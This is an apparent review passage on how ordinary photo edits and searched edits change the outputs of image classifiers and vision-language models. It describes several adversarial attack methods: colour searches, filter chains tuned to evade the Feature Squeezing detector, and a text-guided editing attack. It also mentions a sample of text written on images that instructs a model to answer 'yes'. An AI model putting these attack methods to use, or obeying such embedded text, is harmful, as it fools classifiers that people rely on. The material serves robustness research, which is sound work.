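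Learned features partly fix the problem with shifts. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), shifting pictures by two pixels lowered the scores of two older measures by about 18 points on the same-or-different test, and those of two versions of LPIPS by about 7 and 3. The comparison assumes that the shift wouldn't change people's answers. Ghildyal and Liu's results make that reasonable for one pixel but doubtful for two, since people noticed two-pixel shifts 44% of the time. In their own test, a one-pixel shift changed which picture was rated closer in 12.3% of cases for L2 and 6.8% for LPIPS. They reduced the LPIPS figure to 3.5% by redesigning its network.

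LPIPS can also be a fair guide to which of several networks represents pictures most nearly as people see them. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) tested whether people found two pictures similar when a network represented them in nearly the same way. For three networks, people matched the pairs 96%, 82% and 39% of the time. Using LPIPS in place of people gave 87%, 54% and 4%, which puts the networks in the same order but scores the last two much lower.

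An attacker can exploit LPIPS itself, since it relies on a neural network. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes a search for pictures that look different to people but are close by LPIPS. The search produced pictures 15 to 16 times as far from the originals in L2 as slightly noisy copies were, without a matching rise in the LPIPS score. The opposite search found pictures that looked almost identical but were further apart by LPIPS than two unrelated pictures typically are. A budget measured in LPIPS would therefore allow some changes that people see easily and exclude others that they can't see. Averaging the score over many random transformations, as E-LPIPS does, made both kinds of pictures harder to find.

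More recently, Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures, including LPIPS, with people's ratings of the altered photographs and found that none was reliable across all six attacks. The best measure, TOPIQ, reached a rank correlation of 0.46 for one attack (1 would mean the same order as people's ratings), but it was close to zero for three of the other five.

A single similarity score may be the wrong goal. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) reports about a million judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures, usually with respect to a named aspect such as colour, pose or lighting. Two pictures can be close in one aspect and far apart in another, and a single score can't show this. For instance, a black-and-white filter removes a cat's colour but leaves its shape unchanged. That is a small edit if the labels are "cat" and "dog",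 but not if they are "ginger cat" and "grey cat".

### What a size limit is good for

An attack can be a large, visible change. The recoloured photographs were designed to fool a network and usually did, so they are attacks under the purpose view. They are also attacks under the error view wherever people can still tell what the object is. Only a definition that limits the size of the change excludes them, and having such a limit is no reason to think that a visible change matters less to the classifier's owner.

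A small change also isn't necessarily an attack. Brightening a photograph by a tenth of a stop and adding mild random noise both stay within 8 steps, but they are usually far less effective at changing the label than a perturbation of the same size found by search. If the brightening did change the label, its size wouldn't show whether someone had chosen it for that purpose.

A limit on the size of changes still lets researchers reuse the original labels when they test classifiers. To check that the limit is small enough, they can ask people to label the most misleading examples they can find. Sharif and colleagues' limit of 0.1 fails this check on small photographs. A limit of one step is much safer and can still expose a serious weakness. At that limit, the accuracy of one of Redgrave and Czajka's undefended bird classifiers fell from 73.7% to 0.15%, even though the original labels still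 clearly applied. A good score within the limit is much weaker evidence of how a classifier will handle other changes, since defences built for norm limits have failed against slight rotations and shifts.

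## How often ordinary edits change the output with no attacker

To measure how often ordinary edits change a classifier's output, researchers apply the same edits to every picture or choose edits at random, without using the classifier's outputs to guide the choice. Some report how far accuracy falls and others report how many outputs change, and these two measures can differ greatly.

### Twenty Instagram filters

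*Recognizing Instagram Filtered Images with Feature De-stylization* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019), an early large test of photo filters, applied 20 of Instagram's 40 filters to every picture in ImageNet to create a dataset called ImageNet-Instagram. ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on unfiltered photographs, labelled 76.13% of the original test pictures correctly, but only 67.22% of the filtered ones on average.

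The effect varied widely between filters. "Toaster" lowered accuracy by 29.03 points and "Gotham", which removes the colour, by 21.13. Even "1977", which alters the colours only slightly, lowered it by about 5 points. The average across filters counts each one equally, although people surely don't use them equally often, so it doesn't give the error rate on real Instagram photographs.

Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to the way filters change the features inside the network. Each layer produces many grids of numbers, called channels, which record where in the picture a feature such as an edge or a texture appears. A filter leaves the objects in place but changes the picture's overall style, which shifts and stretches the numbers in the channels. Later layers then receive features unlike those of the original photograph. They compared the features in the last block of layers before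 and after filtering, and found that the filters that changed them most, including "Toaster" and "Gotham", also tended to cause the most errors.

That correlation alone doesn't show that the shifted features cause the errors, but Wu and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift. They added a small network that looks at the picture and predicts two numbers for each channel, γ and β. The channel's values x, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then become:

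γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

This rescales and shifts the channel without changing the original network's weights. Accuracy on filtered pictures improved, which supports the explanation, but the added network was trained on filtered pictures and might have helped in other ways.

### Accuracy can hide flips

Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 photographs right. A filter makes it wrong about 10 of those 80, corrects 6 of its earlier mistakes and turns 4 wrong answers into different wrong answers. Accuracy falls by only 4 points, to 76%, but 20 answers change. If the filter had corrected 10 mistakes instead of 6, accuracy would have stayed at 80%.

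A fall in accuracy therefore gives only the minimum number of labels that changed. The "Toaster" filter must have changed ResNet-50's label on at least 29% of pictures, and the 20 filters together must have changed at least 8.9% of labels, though the true figures could be much higher.

Accuracy can rise while answers become less reliable. Sui and colleagues found that mild corruption sometimes improves the accuracy of vision-language models, partly because it turns wrong answers into right ones that the model only weakly supports. Their benchmark doesn't show how often this happens on typical pictures, because they selected questions that corruption affects. They started with 4,000 questions, kept 1,750 on which the answers of all three small test models varied with the strength of at least one corruption, and chose the final 849 from those.

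### Corruption benchmarks since 2019

In the same year as the Instagram study, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of how well networks handle corrupted images. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) calls it a "standardized, non-adversarial benchmark" covering noise, blur, weather and digital distortions. Each corruption comes in five strengths. To score a network on a corruption, researchers add up its errors at all five strengths and divide by the total for a reference network, originally AlexNet.

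Researchers now run similar tests on vision-language models. *VLM-RobustBench* includes 49 types of change in 133 settings, and its main results cover nine open-weight models. On MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the picture, between 64% and 91% of mild changes lowered accuracy by no more than one point, depending on the model.

The edits that lowered scores most were not the ones that looked worst. Strong darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild version of "glass blur", which scrambles fine detail as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1. Removing the colour reduced them by 3.2 points, and automatic contrast correction didn't reduce them at all. Resampling, which recalculates the pixel grid, caused the largest losses, up to 34 points. The benchmark's makers suggest this is because most of these models first cut the picture into small patches, and resampling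 or bending disturbs the pattern within each patch more than darkening does.

Mirroring a picture from left to right, as many phones do with selfies, lowered scores by 6.9 points. Some of that drop probably does not come from model errors, because the benchmark grades answers against the original picture, as the corrupted-instance definition does. If a question asks what is on the left, a model that answers correctly for the mirrored picture is marked wrong.

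Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 40 types of corruption in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*. On a smaller version of their test, average accuracy fell from 65.0% to 60.1%. Blur lowered it by 9.9 points, compression by 8.8, colour changes by 1.8 and geometric changes by 1.1. One weak model, MiniGPT-4, improved from 27.7% to 28.3%.

The two benchmarks disagree about compression, which *VLM-RobustBench* lists among the changes that models often handle well. The strengths tested may explain the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues spread their five levels over a setting's full range or, if it has no natural upper limit, increase it until people can only just recognise the picture. A photograph sent through a messaging app usually loses much less. In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs* (2026), the same team calls large vision-language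 models "highly vulnerable" to corruptions, which seems too strong for the colour changes that most resemble everyday editing.

### Filters on faces

Face recognition is a simpler task than labelling objects. The program computes a similarity score for two photographs and outputs "same person" if the score exceeds a threshold. A filter flips the result if it moves the score across that threshold.

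Changes to colour and brightness seem to matter little in face recognition. Lo, Pangelinan and King (2023), in *Analysis of Adversarial Image Manipulations*, altered one photograph of each of 500 celebrities by brightening it, darkening it or applying one of four Instagram-style filters. When a commercial program searched other photographs for the same person, it ranked the right person first for 99.6% of the altered pictures, the same share as for the originals. In comparisons of pairs of photographs, brightening raised the share of true matches the program rejected from 0.08% to 0.13%, and the other five changes had smaller effects. Lo and colleagues call these edits adversarial because they wanted to protect people's privacy by making recognition fail, but they didn't use the program's scores to choose the edits.

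Filters that reshape the face do much more harm. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework*, Ozturk, Conwill and colleagues (2025) tested 125 filters, while earlier studies had used at most about a dozen hand-picked ones. They started with 326 filters from two American apps, Instagram and Snapchat, and two Chinese ones, Meitu and Pitu. They grouped the filters by the share of pixels each changed, and took equal numbers from the groups within each app. They then applied the 125 to 3,000 controlled photographs of 500 men and 500 women, with three photographs of each person taken on different days.

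They compared each filtered photograph with unfiltered ones of the same person and of everyone else. They summarised the results with d-prime, the gap between the average scores for "same person" and "different person" pairs, divided by the typical spread of the scores. A high value means the program can easily tell the two kinds of pair apart. The best of the five programs scored 12.66 on unfiltered photographs. The five least harmful Instagram filters lowered this only slightly, to an average of 12.06, but the five most harmful lowered it to 4.59. Those five all warped the shape of the face, often for a joke.

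Instagram filters that changed fewer pixels tended to do more harm. Filters that changed less than 20% of the picture had an average d-prime of 7.99, where lower is worse, against 11.37 for those that changed between 60% and 80%. A likely reason is that a colour filter alters most of the picture without changing the face's shape, while a filter that stretches the nose and mouth affects a smaller area.

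Ozturk and colleagues set the threshold so that the program would wrongly match two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. For the five most harmful filters from each app, their table lists the share of true matches missed as 0.217% for Instagram and 0.756% for Snapchat. These are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake, so the real rates would be about 22% and 76%. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, Instagram's d-prime of 4.59 implies that the program misses about 19% of true matches at this threshold, which is close to 22%. At a threshold ten times stricter, it implies about 37%, and the table lists 0.393%, which also fits if it means 39%.

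Under the same interpretation, the five worst filters from Meitu and from Pitu made the program miss only about 0.3% of true matches. Most Meitu filters and all the Pitu ones add make-up or adjust colour without reshaping the face. All these rates are for each app's worst filters, so a typical filter would cause far fewer misses.

### Small crops and shifts

Cropping a few pixels from an image is a much milder edit than applying a joke filter, but it can still change a vision-language model's answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked a model whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, and it answered "yes". When they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, moving the pixels cut off at the left edge to the right edge, it answered "no".

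They made 27 altered versions of each picture and counted how often the answer changed, rather than how far accuracy fell. For eight of the versions, they cropped up to 16 pixels from every side or added a black border of up to 16 pixels. For five open-weight models, each of these eight edits changed between 4% and 8% of answers, and between 11% and 21% of questions got a different answer after at least one of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, were no more consistent. Each crop or border changed 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's, and shrinking the picture by a tenth changed 8% and 6%.

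Rosenfeld and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answer changed at least once for 93% of questions across all 27 versions of the picture. That figure is a poor measure of the effect of ordinary editing, because six of the versions had text written across the picture, such as an instruction to answer "yes", and those six alone changed at least one answer for 92% of questions. The rotations were also large, at 30 degrees each way, and can change the right answer to a question about direction.

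In tests on one open-weight model, answers changed mostly when the model's confidence was low. Confidence correlated strongly with whether an answer stayed the same under the visual changes (0.76, where 1 is a perfect match). The answers that never changed were right 88% of the time, compared with 79% for all answers. We would expect this pattern if the images whose answers changed lie close to the model's decision boundary.

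### Exposure shifts on questions that need reasoning

Flip rates are highest on questions that a model answers by writing out several steps of reasoning. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduced VISFLIP, a benchmark framework that records which questions flip for a particular model. The paper's main comparison used physics questions with diagrams or scenes from the M3CoT dataset.

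Jung and colleagues applied the prediction-change test to changes in brightness, which normally don't change the right answer to a physics question. Each model first answered a question with the original picture. They then asked the same question 15 more times, each time making the picture brighter or darker by a random amount between 0.45 and 0.65 stops. They counted the question as flipped if any of the 15 answers differed from the first.

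The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it. GPT-5.5 got 6.8% of questions wrong with the original picture. Even if all of those answers flipped, another 2.8% of questions must have gone from a right answer to a wrong one at least once.

| Model | Right on the original picture | Flipped at least once in 15 | Went from right to wrong, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% | 2.8% |
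| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% | 10.2% |

The 9.6% figure for GPT-5.5 is the share of questions for which at least one of 15 shifts changed the answer, not the chance that brightening one picture changes it. The rate per edit could be as low as 0.6% for GPT-5.5 and 4.2% for Gemma-3-12B. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may well have different rates.

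Some of the flips by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may have nothing to do with exposure. Many systems choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question even when nobody has changed the picture. Jung and colleagues removed this randomness from the two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, and all 1,040 replies were identical when they repeated one complete set of tests. They report no such repeat for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, and making 15 attempts instead of one increases the likelihood of a flip by chance. Asking each question 16 times with the original picture would have shown how much of the flip rate to subtract.

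Some evidence suggests that the flips aren't just noise. Of the 41 questions that flipped for GPT-5.5, 31 also flipped for Qwen3-VL-8B, when about 20 would be expected if the two models' flips were unrelated. But this overlap isn't conclusive, because a hard question could make one model's answer change between runs and another's change with the exposure.

Jung and colleagues also tested the two open-weight models with other edits and other kinds of pictures. They stopped after 15 edits if none had caused a flip, so these rates also reflect repeated attempts.

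| Questions | Edit | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Exposure | 42.7% | 61.9% |
| Physics | White balance | 44.3% | 60.6% |
| Physics | JPEG compression, twice | 43.6% | 66.4% |
| Robot scenes | Exposure | 19.1% | 26.3% |
| Robot scenes | Smudged lens | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| Robot scenes | Motion blur | 16.8% | 33.0% |
| Medical images | Contrast and brightness | 58.3% | 51.0% |
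| Medical images | Slight defocus | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Medical images | Rotation of 1.5 to 4 degrees | 57.3% | 63.0% |

How often the output changed generally depended more on the kind of question than on the kind of edit. Exposure, white balance and compression edits changed Qwen's output on the physics questions at almost the same rate, but the rate for exposure was less than half as high on robot scenes. The medical rates may be high partly because Jung and colleagues had removed questions that a model could answer without seeing the image.

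### How a small edit changes a long answer

A model that reasons in writing chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects the next. In one robot question, Qwen wrote identical text for the original picture and the exposure-shifted one until it wrote "a new task" in one reply and "another task" in the other. The rest of the replies differed, and Qwen ended up predicting a different action in each.

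Such splits usually happen where the model's two most likely next tokens are close in probability. Jung and colleagues gave the model both versions of a picture with the same preceding text, and looked for places where the most likely next token differed. At 93.0% of these places, the probabilities of the top two tokens were less than 0.3 apart, compared with 11.7% of places where the most likely token was the same. A long reply has many places where an edit could change the token, so the physics rates probably overstate how often an exposure shift would change a one-word answer such as "cat".

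The model's margin on the original picture barely predicted which answers would flip, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues found a strong link with confidence for short answers. Edits that caused flips moved the model's internal state about as far as edits that didn't, an average distance of 15.2 compared with 15.6, but in different directions. Similarly, in the four-pixel picture, a small step across the boundary matters more than a larger step alongside it.

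Jung and colleagues used those directions to build a correction called FlipDir. When two tokens are nearly tied, FlipDir weakens the part of the model's internal state that points along the directions associated with flips. On exposure-shifted physics questions, FlipDir restored Qwen's original answer in 64.5% of the flipped cases. It also changed about 12% of the answers that the exposure shift had not changed.

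Restoring the original answer isn't always an improvement. Qwen and Gemma were right on about 30% of the pictures that made them flip, and because a flip changes the answer, their original answers in those cases must have been wrong. Jung and colleagues chose to measure consistency, so FlipDir gets credit even when it brings back one of those mistakes.

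## What changes when someone searches among ordinary edits

Someone can search among ordinary edits, such as filters, crops and exposure shifts, by making many versions of a picture, checking the classifier's answer to each and keeping one that it gets wrong. Anyone could have made any of these versions, so the search differs from ordinary editing only in how the version is chosen. A photographer who tries five crops and keeps the best-looking one isn't searching in this sense, because the classifier plays no part in the choice.

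### From one try to a hundred

Suppose a certain kind of random edit flips a picture's label 1% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance that 15 in a row fail is 0.99^15, or 86%, so the chance of at least one flip is 14%. After 100 tries, that chance rises to 63%. The 9.6% flip rate that Jung and colleagues report for GPT-5.5 also covers repeated tries.

Real tries aren't independent, because some pictures flip easily and others never do. The table shows three ways a single random edit could flip 1% of pictures on average.

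| How the flips are spread | After 1 try | After 15 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture flips on 1% of tries | 1% | 14% | 63% |
| One picture in ten flips on 10% of tries, the rest never | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| One picture in a hundred always flips, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first row is the best case for someone who tries edits at random. If some pictures flip more easily than others, the later figures are lower, because extra tries are wasted on pictures that have already flipped or never will. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* reports that errors under random changes typically come from a small share of fragile pictures, which is closer to the lower rows. Someone who learns from failed tries can do better than chance, but not on a picture that no allowed edit can flip. In the four-pixel example, brightening does not change the label, at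 least until some pixel reaches 255.

### Rotations and shifts

The clearest comparison of random and searched edits comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the picture's size, and filled the empty corners with black. They chose the edit in three ways. The first test applied one random edit to each picture. The second tried ten random edits on each picture and kept the one on which the network did worst. The third tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. The table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks.

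| Pictures | Unedited | One random edit | Worst of ten | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Small colour photographs | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

On ImageNet, trying ten random edits instead of one more than doubled the drop in accuracy, from about 13 percentage points to 28. But the tries were far from independent. A single random edit made the network misclassify at least 16.5% of the pictures it had originally got right. If every picture it had originally got right had faced that same risk on each try, accuracy would have fallen to about 12% after ten tries and to practically zero after 775.

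Of the pictures that the network had first labelled correctly, it still labelled 41% correctly under every rotation and shift in the grid. A finer grid might have led it to mislabel more of them, but probably not many more. *Invariance-inducing regularization* (2019), a later paper on the same kind of attack, used a grid of 7,500 rotations and shifts in some of its experiments, and accuracy fell only slightly further than with a coarser grid.

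Rotating a photograph by 30 degrees is hardly a routine edit. Shifts alone are closer to everyday cropping, and they did less harm. ImageNet accuracy was 73.2% after one random shift and 60.4% under the worst of the 25 shifts on the grid. Engstrom and colleagues checked whether the network failed because the edits cut off part of the object. They trained and tested a network on pictures with a black border added so that nothing was lost. Accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 46.6% with one random edit and to 15.4% under the worst edit on the full grid, so missing content can't be the main explanation.

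Following the gradient works well for pixel-by-pixel perturbations, but it helped little here. After 200 gradient steps, ImageNet accuracy was 63.1%, almost the same as after one random edit. The angles that fool a network are scattered, with harmless angles between them, so a search that moves gradually between angles tends to get stuck. Trying ten random edits worked much better, and it requires no knowledge of the network beyond its answers.

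### Colours and filters

The same gap between one try and many appears with colour. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue of all of a picture's pixels by the same random amount, and on later tries also made the colours stronger or weaker. They left each pixel's brightness value unchanged, so the shapes stayed recognisable. On small colour photographs, a single hue shift fooled the network on more than 14% of pictures. With up to 1,000 tries per picture, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 5.7%.

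Many of those shifts produce odd colours, such as a green dog, which few people would choose for looks. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) describes an attack designed to avoid this. It uses another network to divide the picture into regions, leaves people unchanged, and keeps sky, water and plants within natural-looking colours. Other regions, such as walls and curtains, can take any colour. The attack then tries random colours, starting with small changes and allowing larger ones on each try, until the label changes. On ImageNet photographs, it changed ResNet-50's label for 91.7% of pictures and the older AlexNet's for 99.5%.

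How much work this takes depends on the picture. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the attack 500 times on each of thirteen photographs. For some photographs, every run changed the classifier's label, usually after few tries, while for others not every run succeeded.

Baia, Di Bari and Poggioni (2021), in *Effective Universal Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks using a MOE Approach*, searched for a single chain of filters that would fool a network on most pictures. They wrote their own versions of five popular Instagram filters: Clarendon, Juno, Reyes, Gingham and Lark. Each has two settings, one for the strength of its effect and one for how much to blend the result with the original. The five filters can be applied in 120 orders, each with many possible combinations of settings.

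The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a small population of candidate chains, combines and alters them at random, and keeps the best. It scored each chain on how many labels it changed and how rarely a detector called Feature Squeezing flagged the results. Feature Squeezing coarsens and smooths a picture, then flags it if the classifier's output changes a lot.

Baia and colleagues tuned the chain on 200 small colour photographs, where the best version changed 70% of labels. They then applied the tuned chains, without adjustment, to 9,800 other pictures. The best two changed about 64% of labels, and the detector caught only around 3.5% of the successes. But they didn't compare these chains with the same five filters in a random order at random settings. Some of the 64% may therefore come from the filters themselves rather than the search, especially as the pictures were only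 32 pixels wide.

The result also suggests that a search need not be run on each picture it affects. Nobody queried the classifier about the 9,800 new photographs. If Baia and colleagues released their chain as a preset in a photo app, people who liked its look would change labels without searching for anything themselves.

### Edits by text instruction

Software that edits pictures from written instructions gives a searcher far more edits to choose from than five filters do. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, September 2026) describes a method called Adversarial Scenario Attack. It uses three kinds of instruction, which change the background, the weather and atmosphere, or the material and colour of surfaces. The method needs the score that the classifier gives each label, but not the network's weights or gradients.

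The search proceeds in rounds:

1. A vision-language model, Gemma 4 E4B, looks at the picture and its correct label and proposes one edit of each kind.
2. An image editor, FLUX.2, carries out each edit on the original picture.
3. The classifier scores the results. The attack score is the highest score for any wrong label minus the score for the right one, so a positive number means that the classifier is fooled.
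4. The search combines the best edit with the others, one at a time, and keeps a combination only if it raises the attack score.
5. If nothing has worked, Gemma receives the scores and proposes new edits, staying close to the winner and avoiding what the losers had in common.

When an edit fools the classifier, Gemma also compares the edited picture with the original to check that the main subject remains and that the result plausibly follows from the instruction. If Gemma rejects the picture, the search continues, so the success rates depend on how well Gemma judges the edits. Song and colleagues told Gemma not to replace the object or mention another label, but between 0.9% and 6.5% of instructions named another ImageNet category. If the classifier predicted that category, they counted the attempt as a failure, since the edit might have added that object.

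The attack was run on 1,000 photographs, with a limit of 100 queries per photograph. Each query shows the classifier one edited version. The last two networks in the table had training meant to make them resist small perturbations.

| Classifier | Share of pictures that fooled it | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 9.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 87.2% | 13.8 |
| Swin | 89.3% | 12.8 |
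| DeiT | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| Vision Mamba | 90.9% | 11.2 |
| MambaVision | 77.9% | 14.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, hardened | 95.9% | 7.8 |
| Inception-v3, hardened | 97.7% | 6.1 |

The hardened networks were the easiest to fool, so resistance to small perturbations gave no visible protection against a changed background or added snow. Under the same limit, the best of four earlier query-based attacks fooled Swin on only 24% of pictures. This comparison slightly favors the new method, because most query-based attacks restrict pixel changes, while a text-guided edit can repaint most of the picture.

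Song and colleagues say that the edits resemble ordinary user requests. That is believable for any one of them, since people do ask for a beach behind the dog or a rainy street. The study doesn't measure how often such a request would fool a classifier without any search, but the low query counts give a hint. If every edit had the same chance of working, an average of 9.1 queries per success would mean that about 11% of edits fool ResNet-50. The true rate for a first, unguided edit could be lower, because later rounds build on earlier ones, but it is probably not tiny.

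As with the filter chain, some of the discoveries can be reused. Song and colleagues applied instructions that had worked on one picture, unchanged, to 50 new pictures of the same kind of object, 21,500 pictures in all. Instructions found against Swin fooled the eleven classifiers they tested on an average of 43% of the edited pictures. Instructions from a search without the three kinds of edit, the feedback or the combining step fooled them on 31%, so the guidance clearly helped. Both figures seem to include pictures that the classifiers would have got wrong anyway. For example, ResNet-50's rate was 49%, but the ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues tested misclassified 24% of unedited ImageNet photographs.

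### The case for a single scale

If a search mostly finds errors that random changes would sometimes cause, attacks and accidents may be two ways of measuring the same weakness. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue for this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, using random noise. They shift every pixel value, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of, say, 0.1.

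Suppose the decision boundary near a picture is flat, and 1% of the noisy copies land on the wrong side. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across. That part also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many pixels the picture has. A bell curve goes more than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away. In general:

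distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (1% becomes −2.33).

The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of values, which for 150,528 values is 0.1 × 388, or about 39. The nearest error, at a distance of 0.23, is therefore about 167 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is. A change of length 0.23 is equivalent to altering about 3,500 of the 150,528 values by one step each, which nobody could see. So if a classifier has a flat boundary and fails on 1% of very noisy pictures, it must also fail on an invisible change.

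Cutting the classifier's error rate under noise from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error, from 0.23 to 0.48. On this account, tiny adversarial perturbations need no special explanation, because they follow from ordinary unreliability in a space with so many dimensions.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several networks. For each picture, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used gradients to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the prediction. For one photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the nearest image labeled "miniature poodle" was 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one much closer, at 0.024.

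They also use a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If at least 1% of the noisy copies are errors, then at least half of all the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A flat boundary is the best case, because any other shape brings errors at least as close. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, not to the clean picture. It means that nobody can remove the errors near noisy pictures without almost eliminating accidental errors.

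Training results are mostly consistent with this. Networks trained on perturbations found by search made fewer errors under random noise, and networks trained on noise became moderately harder to attack. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that later turned out not to work, and none of them had improved accuracy under noise either.

The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of edit. Both kinds of training made networks worse at handling heavy fog and strong contrast changes. On the most severe contrast change, a network trained on searched perturbations was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that, on rotated and shifted digits, a network trained to resist small perturbations scored 1.2% on the full grid, compared with 26% for an ordinary one. If there is a single scale, it seems to apply only within one family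 of changes.

The geometry is also different when an edit has only a few settings. Ford and colleagues point out that in three dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a typical length of about 0.17, which is less than the distance of 0.23 to the nearest error. A rotation combined with two shifts has only three settings, so it doesn't offer the huge number of directions in which a much smaller change could cause an error. Someone who searches among such edits gains mainly by trying many of them.

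### Why a searcher is still a different risk

Even if accidents and attacks come from the same errors, the accident rate doesn't determine how likely a search is to succeed. In the first table, classifiers with the same 1% accident rate give a searcher anywhere from a 1% to a 63% chance of success after 100 tries. An owner who measures only random edits can't tell these classifiers apart.

Training can also improve a network's accuracy on random edits without doing much for its accuracy on the worst ones. When Engstrom and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to the training of their ImageNet network, its accuracy on random edits rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, but its accuracy under the worst of 775 edits rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%. Training on the worst of ten random edits instead raised accuracy to 73.2% on random edits and 52.8% under the worst of the 775. Random edits in training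 did much more for the digit network, raising its score on the full grid from 26% to 96%, but the ImageNet photographs are closest to real use.

A searcher can also choose which mistake to cause. When Hosseini and Poovendran reran their colour search to target a particular wrong label, it succeeded 35.4% of the time. There were nine wrong labels, so the search could produce about three of them for the average picture. An accidental mistake may well be harmless, because nobody chose the wrong label for its effect.

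The difference grows further when someone can reuse a successful edit. If a service makes accidental errors on 1% of a million uploads, the 10,000 errors fall on whichever pictures happen to be fragile. But as Goodfellow pointed out, a searcher who finds one version that works can keep sending it. A classifier without any randomness will misclassify that file 100% of the time. Ford and colleagues don't dispute this danger, but they argue that errors on randomly corrupted pictures already show that a model isn't secure. That is a reason to fix accidental errors first, though it doesn't make the two risks equal.

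Worst-case performance can also be misleading when nobody is searching for edits that fool the network. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* gives the example of a network that reads medical scans from imperfect machines. One network might withstand every allowed change on 80% of scans but often fail under random noise on the rest. Another might fail under at least one allowed change on many more scans, yet give the right answer for 95% of random changes overall. The second would misdiagnose fewer patients, although someone searching for such edits could fool it more often.

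A classifier's owner can also hinder a searcher with measures that don't prevent accidents, such as limiting the number of tries. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, ImageNet accuracy was 48% with ten tries and 31% with 775. A limit helps less if the searcher can practise on another classifier. The edited pictures that Song and colleagues found using Swin fooled ten other networks 37% to 62% of the time, although the search never queried those networks.

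## Who decides what the edited picture shows

A classifier's answer can only be wrong if the edited picture has a right answer, and some edits make it unclear whether there is one. Suppose someone crops a photograph labelled "dog" so that only the tennis ball beside the dog remains. Someone else recolours a brown bear white, and most people would take it for a polar bear. A third person retouches a photograph of a melanoma to remove the uneven edge that revealed what it was.

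A researcher could decide what these edited pictures now show by keeping the original's label, asking people, using another model, or finding out what was in front of the camera. The table leaves out the other model, whose output could match the answer from any of the other three methods.

| Edit | Original's label | What people would probably say | What the camera photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
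| Dog and ball, cropped to the ball | dog | tennis ball | a dog and a ball |
| Brown bear, recoloured white | brown bear | polar bear | a brown bear |
| Melanoma, retouched | melanoma | harmless mole | a melanoma |

### Keeping the original's label

Research on small perturbations usually gives the edited picture the original's label, which avoids labelling it again. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how safe this is by looking for small changes that alter what people see but not the classifier's answer. They used handwritten digits, the only pictures for which researchers could at the time train networks to withstand fairly large perturbations.

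Their program took a digit, such as an 8, and searched the dataset for the closest picture of a different digit, such as a 3, rotating and shifting the candidates slightly to line them up. It then copied over just enough groups of differing pixels to turn the 8 into a 3. Another version could change every pixel, but only by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced a limit.

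Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Limit on the change | Relabelled, altered by program | Relabelled, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
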